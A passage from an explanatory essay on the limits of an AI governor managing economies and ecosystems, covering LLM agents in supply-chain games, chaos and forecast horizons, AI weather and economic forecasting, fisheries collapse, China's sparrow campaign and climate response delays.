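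Costs varied widely even between identical games. Over 30 games, Qwen's averaged 1,585 but once reached 2,847, and GPT-5 mini's averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644. Small differences between games grew from week to week and from the retailer up to the factory, even when customers bought exactly four cases every week. Long and colleagues asked the model for each order 10 or 100 times and took the most common answer. This did not help, which suggests that the problem was a poor ordering policy rather than random noise. Further training on simulated games, with costs as the feedback, cut Qwen's average cost to 952 and its worst result to 1,353.

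Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested more recent models in a similar game, with a port between the factory and an importer. Even in normal weather, the models did worse than a simple formula that orders enough each day to bring stock plus orders on the way up to a fixed level. Costs were higher than the formula's by 4 percent with GPT-6.1 Terra, 16 percent with GPT-6.2 Sol, 44 percent with Claude Opus 5.5 and 77 percent with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The first three took account of roughly half to nine tenths of the orders on the way, much more than Sterman's players. Sonnet never took account of more than 27 percent, and in two of the four positions it ordered more when more was already coming.

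Joo and colleagues then added a typhoon with a 50 percent chance of closing the port for three days. They warned the agents six days before the possible closure, early enough for the importer's orders on the first two days to arrive in time. In the best response they tested, only the importer stocked up, by half the expected shortage, and the warning lowered costs slightly. All four AI-run chains did worse on average with the warning than without it, although the difference was clear only for Opus and Sonnet. Most of the agents over-ordered, including retailers and wholesalers that did not get their goods directly through the port. Sonnet's overreaction cost about six times what the typhoon itself would be expected to cost a well-run chain.

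These results reflect how people use the models more than what AI can do. Joo and colleagues set the models to reason very little and tested them on only ten patterns of demand. Any of these models could presumably write the winning formula as a short program and follow it. But a government that asked a model each morning how much to order might do worse than one that put the formula in a spreadsheet.

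### When fast controllers react to one another

So far each controller has faced a system slower than itself, but on May 6, 2010, fast trading programs reacted to one another. According to the report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large investor set a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of stock index futures at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly began trading them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster.

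The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points during the day, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. In the futures market, prices began to rise soon after the exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

Each trader had cut its delay almost to nothing, and a lone controller with so little delay would have been very stable. But the traders were responding to price and volume figures that their own trades had produced. The investor's program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more, when much of it was the same contracts changing hands again. A governor made up of thousands of fast agents, each adjusting its own tax or subsidy in response to the others, could have similar trouble unless someone coordinated them or slowed them down.

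### Earlier news and shorter delays

A mountain biker can see a bend in the trail long before reaching it but feels a rock only on hitting it. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, imitated this with a winding trail on a screen and a steering wheel that jolted. In their model, when each disturbance can be at most 1 in size, the smallest worst-case error is

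max(0, delay − advance warning) + 1/(2^R − 1)

where *R* is the number of bits of information that the controller gets in each time step. A month of extra warning is worth exactly as much as a month less delay, and once the warning is as long as the delay, the first term vanishes. The second term shrinks very quickly. With five bits a month, it is only about 0.03. For a single quantity with an 18-month delay and no warning, more detailed data would therefore hardly improve the worst case, which is an error of 18.

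Governments can see some problems coming, like the bend in the trail. Birth records show how many six-year-olds will need school places in five years, and a school can usually open in less time than that. A shortage of places is therefore mostly a failure of planning or politics, and a cleverer governor could prevent much of it. A sudden oil shock is more like the rock, because it comes with little warning. Intelligence can keep the government from overreacting, as a good ordering rule does in the beer game, but it can't eliminate the months of delay before the response takes effect.

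Collecting more information can also lengthen the delay. Ballotta and colleagues studied a ring of vehicles that stay in formation by comparing their positions. If every extra link slows all the messages, the formation does best when each vehicle receives messages from only some of the others. Linking every vehicle to all the others is best only if the extra links add no delay. Similarly, a central governor that waited for reports from every town could do worse than one that acted on a few early reports.

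## How far ahead chaotic systems can be predicted

A governor can compensate for a delay by forecasting, but only if its forecasts stay accurate for as long as the delay lasts. For some systems nobody can forecast that far ahead, because small errors in the forecaster's knowledge of the present grow until they make the forecast useless.

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, even though it follows fixed rules and stays within its usual range. If the forecaster's initial error is e₀, then after a time *t* it has grown to about

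error = e₀ · e^(λt)

Here λ (lambda), the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. Setting the error equal to the largest one the forecaster can tolerate, and solving for the time, gives

T = (1/λ) · ln(tolerance / e₀)

If the tolerated error is as large as the system's ordinary swings, T is the forecast horizon, the time beyond which a prediction is no more accurate than the long-run average.

Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days. The forecaster knows today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, and the forecast becomes useless once it is off by 3.2 degrees. That takes five doublings, so the horizon is 10 days. Thermometers a thousand times more precise would add ten doublings and extend the horizon to 30 days, and another thousandfold improvement would extend it to 50. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes these as logarithmic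 returns. The horizon in this example does not depend on the computer's speed. A faster machine can run a finer model and finish sooner, but it starts from the same thermometer readings.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger worked out an example for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. A pinball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the next. The player wants to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible.

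If the ball arrives slightly to one side of where the player aimed, it strikes the disk where the surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least the error divided by *R*. Reflection doubles it, and the ball then travels at least *L* before it hits anything else. So

new error ≥ (2L / R) × old error = 5 × old error

Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing a ball more accurately than about the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ meters. After 12 bounces, that error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the center could miss. A player who can aim to a tenth of a millimeter can no longer predict the ball's path by the fourth bounce. Aiming a million times more accurately extends the prediction by only eight or nine bounces.

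### Lorenz and the smallest scales

In pinball, a better measurement always lets you predict a little further ahead. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this may not be true of the atmosphere. Small weather systems change faster than large ones, so an error in a single cloud grows faster than an error in a storm. In his model, forecasters could predict individual clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary storms a few days ahead and the largest weather patterns a few weeks ahead.

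To see why this can put a fixed limit on forecasts, imagine weather stations 1,000 km apart, and suppose that errors of that size take 5 days to spoil the forecast for a continent. With stations 500 km apart, the errors start out smaller and must first grow to 1,000 km. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz had in mind, each such step takes about 0.63 times as long as the next larger one, so this one takes 3.1 days. Halving the distance again adds 2 days, and the total approaches

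5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.2 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Stations 1 km apart would already allow predictions 13.4 days ahead. Placing them a meter apart would take a million times as many stations and extend that by about two hours.

The argument depends on how much energy the small scales contain. If they contain little enough, each halving adds the same amount of time and the fixed limit disappears. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar figure of two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, rather than to Lorenz. Charney's group had found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. In more recent simulations, the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

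### AI weather forecasts in 2026

Weather forecasting gives some idea of how much a large gain in speed helps prediction. Once trained, AI weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than models that solve the equations of physics, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many national weather services rely on, began issuing AI forecasts in 2025. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that its AI model's errors are 5 to 15 percent lower than its physics model's for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain, this gives up to one extra day of warning. The AI model also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much better, but tends to underestimate their strength.

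The extra accuracy comes from training the models on about forty years of weather records. Speed helps by making forecasts available sooner. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that skips the usual step of reconstructing the state of the whole atmosphere and produces a forecast within minutes of the latest measurements. The prototype could in principle update its forecast every half hour, which would let a government act sooner on a flood warning.

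AI forecasts now also reach further. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduces an experimental model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead and matches the physics-based system from the second week to the sixth. It predicts part of a slow tropical weather pattern, the Madden–Julian Oscillation, about eight days further ahead than the physics model. But forecasts at this range give only probabilities. In late November the model predicted that Christmas week would probably be about 1 degree warmer than normal across most of Europe. That might help a gas supplier, but it can't be used to predict whether it will snow on Christmas Eve. Most of the information about today's weather is still lost after about two weeks, and the remaining forecast skill comes largely from slow patterns like the Madden–Julian Oscillation.

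### Testing the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim used Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast to test whether better starting conditions could extend a forecast past the limit. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and adjusted the recorded starting weather until GraphCast best reproduced the two weeks that followed. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary measurement errors, but they cut the ten-day forecast error by 86 percent. In 61 cases they ran the method out to 32 days, and the forecasts stayed useful for an average of 27.5 days.

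However, Vonich and Hakim found these starting conditions by using the weather that followed, which no forecaster can do. The adjustments also corrected some of GraphCast's own mistakes. The same starting conditions reduced the error of a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, by 21 percent after four days, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting weather alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This improved the forecasts about as much, so the improvement from either adjustment cannot show whether the original error came from the starting data or the model.

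Such models may also be unable to test Lorenz's limit, because they lack the rapid growth of very small errors that causes it. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. In a simplified atmosphere, AI models trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth but predicted the large-scale weather about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves an hour at a time had more realistic error growth but gave useful forecasts for only 2 days.

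Vonich and Hakim reply that they checked their forecasts against real weather, and suggest that small errors may affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought. If so, better measurements could eventually extend forecasts well past two weeks. Their results make the limit less certain, though no one yet knows how to find the right starting conditions in advance. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' finding is also relevant to governing an economy. If errors in the details grew fast enough, a governor that modeled every shop and household might predict national output worse than one that learned only how the totals move.

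### Forecasting economies and politics

Nobody has proved that a national economy is chaotic. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) says that markets are probably chaotic to some extent, but that chaos is hard to prove in systems with so many parts. Economists can still measure how far ahead their forecasts are more accurate than the long-run average. Jörg Breitung and Malte Knüppel did this in 2021 for a large survey of professional forecasters, and found that predictions of the main economic variables contained very little information beyond two to four quarters ahead. In 2007, John Galbraith and Greg Tkacz found that forecasts of some quantities were useful several years ahead, and forecasts of others only a month or two ahead.

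In the recession example, a governor that decided instantly would still wait 24 months for its policy to take full effect. Current growth forecasts are useful for at most 12 months ahead. Turning points are especially hard to predict. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani counted 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. By April of the year before each recession, the average private forecaster had predicted only five.

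It's unclear how much a superintelligent forecaster could improve on this record. Some of the failure may come from poor data and models. The record also understates what forecasters know, because it omits recessions that governments foresaw and prevented.

Economists do much better when they know the shock and need only work out its effects. In May 2020, Anton Pichler and colleagues at Oxford predicted that Britain's lockdown would leave national output in the second quarter 21.5 percent below its level at the end of 2019. The actual fall was 22.1 percent. Their model was similar to agent-based models, which simulate individual households and firms and calculate totals from their behavior, but it simulated whole industries, each with its own stocks and suppliers. It also used a survey of analysts about which supplies each industry could temporarily do without. A steelworks, for example,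 needs iron to keep running but can go months without consultants.

This was the kind of reasoning Forrester thought people were bad at, and the computer did it well. But the forecast looked only one quarter ahead, and the government had caused the shock. No model of British industry could have predicted the virus. Agent-based models have also begun to compete with standard statistical models in ordinary times. In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published one of Austria that could match them in forecasting growth and inflation, so it shares their short horizon.

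The accuracy of political forecasts also depends on the subject. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues checked predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. A weapons program takes many years and leaves traces, while a state such as the Soviet Union can break up within months.

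### AI forecasters against the best people

The best human forecasters of politics and economics are the "superforecasters", whom Tetlock's group picked out through large forecasting tournaments. Researchers compare them with AI systems using the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and someone who always gives 70 percent to the outcome that occurs scores 0.09.

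*Foresight Arena* (2026) lists early results from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions about future events on which lower scores are better. Superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121. The best AI models of 2024 scored 0.122 with access to prediction market odds and 0.136 without it. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, extended the trend and estimated that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, give or take about a year. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, published in September 2026, reports that the gap has narrowed but not closed. However, it relies on studies from 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the gap may already be gone.

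If AI overtook superforecasters, we still wouldn't know how much further forecasts could improve, because nobody knows the lowest possible error on these questions. If most of the superforecasters' remaining error comes from events that were still undetermined when they answered, AI will soon reach a limit only slightly better than their performance. If most of it comes from clues that people overlooked, AI may be able to improve much further.

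### Would a superintelligence plan much better?

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to question the common assumption that a superintelligence would far outdo people at nearly everything. It could far outplay people at chess, as computers do, but not at tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly. Pinball between the disks is so unpredictable that even an ideal player would do badly. If long-range strategy is more like pinball than chess, superhuman intelligence will add little to it.

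According to AI Impacts' summary, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that in running companies and countries, detailed analysis helps most over short horizons, where prediction is possible. Over long horizons, they argue, simple rules of thumb do about as well as anything. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. A company run by an AI might therefore do no better than one run by a person with good AI advisers.

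AI Impacts accepts part of this but doubts the conclusion. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is hard, so a very intelligent planner could still do it better. The Swedish data also have another explanation. If voters and company boards also choose leaders for charisma, the leaders' intelligence will be less exceptional, even if intelligence helps them do the job.

Other critics point out that people build railways and eradicate diseases, so chaos does not make planning hopeless. The important question is how many regularities people have not yet found, and we cannot answer it with chaos theory. AI weather models are a small piece of evidence that some remain, because they extended rain forecasts by up to a day using records that meteorologists had already studied for decades.

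A modest gain in forecasting range can matter a great deal if it lets a forecast reach past the delay before a policy takes effect. Suppose people can forecast the economy 9 months ahead and an AI governor can forecast it 18 months ahead. If a policy takes 15 months to work, only the AI can time it properly. Barak and Edelman are probably right that the AI's advantage shrinks as the horizon grows, but it could still be large over the periods for which governments make most of their decisions.

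A planner can also avoid relying on forecasts it cannot make. Heninger notes that professional pinball players rarely let the ball bounce among the disks. They catch it on a flipper and send it up a ramp that returns it to them. Similarly, a city can build storm drains without knowing when the next storm will come, as long as it knows how often heavy storms occur. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when single events are not. The exception is a system whose statistics also shift unpredictably, in which case drains sized for the last century's rainfall may be too small for this century's.

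### Controlling chaos with small nudges

The strongest reply is that chaos can be an advantage, because a tiny push can grow into a large change just as a tiny error can. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 how to use this. A chaotic system passes close to many regular cycles that it could in principle follow forever, but they are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. Their method is to pick one of these cycles, wait until the system comes near it, and then make a small correction on every round to keep it there.

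Suppose the distance from the chosen cycle triples on each round:

next distance = 3 × distance + push

If the system is 0.1 from the cycle, a push of −0.3 puts it back on. If 0.3 is the strongest push available, the controller must wait until the system comes within 0.1. After that, with a measurement error of at most 0.01, the system stays within 0.03 of the cycle and no push needs to exceed 0.12. But if the measurement arrives one round late, its error triples before the controller can use it, and the system may stray 0.09 from the cycle. Each further round of delay triples that distance again.

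Within months, William Ditto and colleagues made the method work on a metal ribbon bending chaotically in a magnetic field. Small changes to the field kept the ribbon swaying in a steady rhythm.

Controlling the weather this way has so far worked only in simulations. In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tried it on Lorenz's best-known model, which has three variables and flips unpredictably between two kinds of behavior. Their controller ran several forecasts at once, and whenever one predicted a flip, it nudged the system toward a forecast without one. It prevented the flips with nudges less than 3 percent as large as the errors in its measurements. The following year, Sun, Miyoshi and Serge Richard reduced the number of extreme events in a model with 40 variables arranged in a ring, like points on a circle of latitude.

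These controllers had advantages that a government would lack. The forecasting model was an exact copy of the simulated world. Measurements came often and on time, and the controller could change the simulated weather directly. In the early 2000s, Ross Hoffman and colleagues used a more realistic model to calculate how to move a simulated Hurricane Iniki about 100 km off its path within six hours. Their solution changed temperatures and winds over a wide area all at once.

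Even a "small" change to the weather can be enormous by human standards. Warming all the air above a square 500 km on each side by one degree takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ joules, roughly what the world's power stations produce in eight days. Starting earlier reduces the push needed, by the same formula that limits forecasts:

push needed = desired change × e^(−λT)

If errors double every two days, a push of 0.1 degrees changes the temperature ten days later by 3.2 degrees, and a push of 0.0001 degrees has about the same effect after thirty days. But to choose the right push thirty days ahead, the controller has to know today's weather to within about 0.0001 degrees, and if Lorenz was right, even that would not be enough. A controller that can't predict that far ahead must keep measuring and correcting, and AI Impacts expects that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their inputs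 daily.

An economy offers fewer chances to correct course. A central bank changes its interest rate about eight times a year, works from figures that are weeks or months old, and waits a year or more for each change to take full effect. Small adjustments could keep an economy on a chosen path only if errors grew slowly enough to allow for these delays, and nobody has reliably measured how fast errors grow in an economy.

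## Ecosystems and climate: thresholds, and effects that surface elsewhere and later

A fishery gives a governor years to correct a mistake, but the mistake can take even longer to show. Suppose a stock of *N* tonnes of fish grows each year by

growth = r·N·(1 − N/K)

Here *r* is the growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful, and *K* is the largest stock the sea can feed. Suppose *r* is 0.4 a year and *K* is 1,000,000 tonnes. A small stock adds little because it has few fish to breed, and a stock at *K* adds nothing because there is no spare food. Growth peaks at *rK*/4, or 100,000 tonnes a year, when the stock is half of *K*. This is the largest catch that can continue forever.

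Now suppose the governor sets the quota at 105,000 tonnes when the stock is at half its maximum size. In the first year the stock shrinks by 5,000 tonnes, or 1 percent. The governor measures the stock with a yearly survey whose typical error is 20 percent, or 100,000 tonnes, twenty times the loss. Real surveys can be about this uncertain. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Assessment of Divisions 2J+3KL Capelin to 2025* (2026) estimates the stock of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, at 766,000 tonnes, with a 90 percent range of 560,000 to 1,070,000.

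| Year | Stock (tonnes) | Loss over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 447,000 | 6,000 |
| 20 | 366,000 | 12,000 |
| 25 | 288,000 | 23,000 |
| 30 | 117,000 | 64,000 |
| 32 | 0 | – |

The decline speeds up because a smaller stock grows less, while the quota stays the same. One survey cannot reveal it, but a series can. If each survey has an error of *s*, the uncertainty in the yearly trend after *n* surveys is

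standard error = s · √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

If each survey has an error of 20 percent, it takes 21 annual surveys for the expected decline to reach twice its standard error, a common test for telling a trend from noise. By then 20 years have passed, more than a quarter of the stock has gone, and 12 years remain before the rest is lost. A governor that analyzed each survey in a microsecond would not detect the decline any sooner. Four independent surveys a year would halve the error and reveal the decline after about 14 years.

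However, a good planner could avoid the collapse without detecting the mistake. It could set the quota at 21 percent of the latest survey estimate, which in the first year also comes to about 105,000 tonnes. The catch would then fall along with the stock, which would settle at around 475,000 tonnes and yield almost 100,000 a year. Survey errors would push the quota up or down by about 20 percent from one year to the next, which fishing crews would dislike, but these errors would not cause the stock to collapse.

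### Thresholds and early warnings

A lower fixed quota is safer, but the stock can still collapse if it falls too far. At 90,000 tonnes, growth equals the catch at two stock sizes, 658,000 and 342,000 tonnes. A stock above the lower figure moves toward 658,000 and stays there. If disease or a cold winter pushes it below 342,000, the same quota drives it to zero. Ecologists call a large stock and no stock alternative stable states because either can persist under the same conditions.

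In this simple model, closing the fishery always brings the fish back as long as some are left. Some real systems have a threshold beyond which they do not recover when the pressure stops. In a shallow lake, water plants hold down the mud and keep the water clear. Fertilizer washing in from farms feeds algae, which shade the plants until they die. The wind then stirs up the bare mud, and the water stays too murky for plants to return. Clearing the lake may require cutting fertilizer far below its old level and keeping it there for years.

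A system near a threshold often recovers more slowly from small shocks. Without fishing, the example stock recovers about two thirds of a small loss in 2.5 years. With a quota of 90,000 tonnes this takes 8 years, and with 99,000 it takes 25. Slower recovery lets the effects of successive shocks add up, so the stock varies more widely and each year's figure resembles the last more closely. Either change can serve as an early warning.

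The amount of data needed is again the problem. In the example, the correlation between one year's deviation and the next rises from 0.67 without fishing to 0.88 at a quota of 90,000 tonnes. Measuring the first figure accurately enough to tell it from the second would take about 50 yearly surveys, even if every survey were perfect.

Early warnings work better in systems that change quickly. In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported an experiment in which they slowly added largemouth bass to a small lake in Michigan to change its food web. Warning signs appeared in measurements of the algae more than a year before the change was complete. Michael Pace, Carpenter and others later fertilized the same lake until their sensors gave a warning, then stopped, and the algal bloom faded. Algae reproduce within days and the sensors took readings around the clock, so one summer provided as much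 evidence as a cod fishery might in a century. An automatic governor could manage a system this fast and closely measured well.

A run of stormy years can also cause a false alarm by making a stock vary more widely when no threshold is near. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that looking back at past collapses can be misleading. In their simulations, populations that collapsed by chance had often shown the supposed warning signs beforehand. Even a good test can give mostly false alarms if few systems are in danger. Suppose 2 of a country's 100 fish stocks are near a threshold. If the test detects 80 percent of such stocks and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, it will flag about 11 stocks, of which fewer than 2 are in danger. The governor must then either restrict about ten healthy fisheries or risk losing one or two.

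Chaos limits what a governor can foresee in some ecosystems but not in others. *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems* (2022) tested 172 records of animal and plankton populations and found evidence of chaos in more than 30 percent. Older models that follow a single variable had classified less than 10 percent as chaotic. Chaos was most common in plankton and insects and least common in birds and mammals, and errors grew more slowly in species with longer generations. Even a superintelligent AI may therefore be unable to forecast a plague of insects far ahead. For species with longer generations, scarce data and unexpected changes in the environment are probably bigger obstacles than chaos.

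### The collapse of the northern cod

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the world's largest fisheries. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), the catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock declined in the 1970s, partly recovered in the 1980s and collapsed in the early 1990s. The government imposed a fishing moratorium in 1992, and the stock reached its lowest point in 1995.

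The cod collapse had several causes. For most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s, fishing killed more cod than natural causes did. Then the water turned extremely cold, and in 1991 the capelin collapsed. Without fishing, natural causes would have killed less than a third of the adult cod in a year before then, but more than nine tenths at the worst point, between 1992 and 1994. Scientists still do not fully understand why the natural death rate changed so much.

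Managers also had misleading data. In the 1980s government scientists overestimated the cod stock, partly because they relied on trawlers' hourly catch. Cod gather in dense groups, so crews could still fill their nets when few fish were left elsewhere. A better analyst might well have noticed the problem. But when scientists recommended cutting the 1989 quota to 125,000 tonnes, the government set it at 235,000, because the lower figure would have put thousands of people out of work. A more intelligent ministry would still have had to choose between protecting the cod and protecting jobs, although an earlier warning would have allowed smaller cuts.

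Recovery took much longer than the collapse. Fishing has killed less than 5 percent of the adult cod each year since 2004, yet the moratorium lasted until 2024. The capelin have not returned to their former numbers. Since 1990, another cod stock, in the neighboring northern Gulf of St. Lawrence, has been in what Fisheries and Oceans Canada calls the critical zone. In 2025 it was at 30 percent of the level it needs to leave that zone. It is hard to say whether these stocks crossed a threshold or are slow to recover, because the two look much the same for the first few decades.

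The official assessment now places northern cod in the "healthy zone", with a probability of 70 percent. The spawning stock grew from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, but *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery*, a statement by the conservation group Oceana Canada, attributes the label largely to lower benchmarks. The official assessment partly supports this explanation, reporting that the stock's status has tended to improve more with each assessment than the amount of fish would justify.

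In June 2026 the government set a commercial quota of 59,000 tonnes, an increase that worried another conservation group, Oceans North (2026). Official projections show that the quota alone does not determine whether the stock shrinks. With no fishing, the stock has a 21 percent chance of being smaller in 2029 than in 2026. The chance is 36 percent with total catches of about 43,000 tonnes a year, and 53 percent with 86,000.

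An AI governor could probably improve on this assessment. Fishing crews have been returning fewer of the tags that scientists attach to cod than the size of the catch would suggest. The scientists could not explain the shortfall, so they left out all tagging data since 2020. A system that could examine every boat's records might find the cause, and might also forecast capelin better. But there was no research trawl survey in 2021 or 2022, and no analysis can recover the missing data.

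### Managers with no rivals

Putting a single governor in charge of a fishery would remove the competition between boats, but it might not stop overfishing. The usual explanation for overfishing is the tragedy of the commons, in which each boat takes too much because any fish it leaves will go to someone else. The economist Erling Moxnes tested whether people would overfish without competitors. His *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* reports an experiment with 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector. Each had sole control of an identical simulated fish stock, starting before anyone had fished it. On average they built 60 percent more fishing capacity than they needed and reduced the stock to 15 percent below its best level.

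The mistake is easy to make because an unfished stock contains a large surplus that people can catch only once. In the example fishery, running the stock down from 1,000,000 tonnes to the most productive level of 500,000 yields half a million tonnes on top of each year's growth. A manager who sees the big early catches and buys boats to match will have far too many boats when the surplus runs out.

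*Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* (Moxnes, 1996) describes an earlier experiment in which participants set reindeer quotas for a district where too many animals had already eaten most of the lichen. Every participant allowed too much grazing. Moxnes blamed mental models that ignored change over time. As with the bathtub, the lichen keeps shrinking even under a smaller herd if the animals eat more than grows back. People tend to look for the herd size that suits the pasture, but they first need a much smaller herd so the pasture can recover.

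These are the errors Forrester thought people make in every complex system. A computer given the growth equation would easily avoid them, but nobody is given the equation for a real sea, and a single manager without it can still do a lot of damage.

### China's war on sparrows

The Four Pests campaign of 1958 shows what can happen when a powerful planner acts on one link of a food web. China's government set out to rid the country of rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. It included sparrows because they eat grain, although they also eat insects that feed on crops. Scientists warned the government about this, but the campaign still wiped out sparrows in most of the country.

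Killing sparrows to protect grain can shrink the harvest, even under simple assumptions. Suppose sparrows eat 2 percent of a harvest, and the insects they catch would have eaten 5 percent. Killing the sparrows then causes a net loss of 3 percent. A planner who looks only at the grain that sparrows eat will expect a gain, but the insects will cause a larger loss a season later.

The campaign coincided with the forced collectivization of farming and with the Great Famine of 1959–61, which killed tens of millions of people, so its own effect is hard to isolate. In *Campaigning for Extinction*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) used newly digitized farm records and a model of where sparrows could live to compare counties, since killing the birds should have done the most harm where sparrows had lived most easily. After the campaign, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost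 an extra 5.3 percent of its rice and 8.7 percent of its wheat. The state's grain collections made the shortage worse. Frank and colleagues estimate that mortality was 9.6 percent higher in the counties most suitable for sparrows, which implies nearly two million additional deaths.

The estimate depends on those counties not having suffered more for some unrelated reason. But the recovery of the harvests also supports the estimate, and it shows that the damage to the ecosystem was temporary. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers say that the government reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, and that rice and wheat yields were back to their earlier levels by 1965.

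A superintelligent planner would probably have foreseen the insects, as China's own scientists did. But it might have missed a less familiar link, because no one has fully mapped most food webs. A trial in a few counties would have exposed the problem within a harvest or two and left plenty of sparrows elsewhere. VoxDev, a website that summarizes development research, also warns against sweeping campaigns that override expert dissent. A governor that could carry out its plan everywhere at once could also make a national mistake, so it would need a rule against acting nationwide before the trial results came in.

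### Teaching machines to manage nature

Researchers have begun to train AI systems for this kind of work, mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards that follow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a test on a simulated fishery that uses a scaled-down version of the growth equation in the example above. It compares seven approaches with a known best policy. One is a greedy agent that catches 50 percent more than the stock can sustain. Starting with half the fish the sea can support, it would leave none in about eight years. The main purpose of the test is to see how much experience each method needs, which matters because a real fishery provides only one year of experience per year.

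A learning program can at best match the textbook answer for a single species with a known equation, but it can help more when species interact. In 2023 Felipe Montealegre-Mora, Carl Boettiger and colleagues trained a program on a simulated fishery with three interacting species. It did better than the two standard rules of catching a fixed share of the stock or leaving a fixed number of fish in the sea. It learned to vary the number left according to how the other species were doing. Canadian managers could use such a rule for cod and capelin if the simulation correctly described the link between the two species.

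Daniele Silvestro and colleagues applied the same technique to conservation in 2022. Their program chose which areas to protect with a limited budget. In simulations, it saved more species than simpler methods, such as protecting the places with the most species. Regular monitoring improved the results further, even when it was as inaccurate as volunteer surveys. This is encouraging for a governor because rough data cost much less than precise data.

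An AI may help most where fisheries are not managed at all. Ray Hilborn and colleagues found in 2020 that the fish stocks scientists assess, which supply about half the world's reported marine catch, were growing on average. Most unassessed stocks are in places that cannot afford the scientists. An AI could do the analysis for thousands of these stocks at little cost, but people would still have to count the fish.

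### How slowly the climate responds

The climate has a longer delay than any fishery because the ocean takes so long to warm. A rough estimate of the time it takes to get about two thirds of the way to a new temperature is

response time ≈ heat needed to warm the ocean by 1 degree / extra heat lost to space per year at 1 degree of warming

For the top 75 meters of the ocean, this comes to about 6 years. The whole ocean is about fifty times deeper, so the same formula gives roughly 300 years. The surface therefore does part of its warming within a decade, while the deep water keeps absorbing heat for centuries.

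A single release of carbon dioxide has its greatest effect on temperature about ten years later, according to a 2014 study by Katharine Ricke and Ken Caldeira. They put the likely range at 7 to 31 years. For the first decade, the warming of the upper ocean outweighs the gradual removal of the gas by plants and seawater. After that the two roughly cancel out, and most of the warming lasts for centuries. Larger releases take longer to reach their peak effect.

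The effects of emissions cuts take even longer to detect. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so halving emissions slows warming but doesn't stop it. Suppose a policy immediately cut the rate of warming from 0.2 to 0.1 degrees per decade. Because natural variation moves the global average temperature by around 0.1 degrees from year to year, confirming the change would take about 17 years of measurements, by the formula used for the fish surveys.

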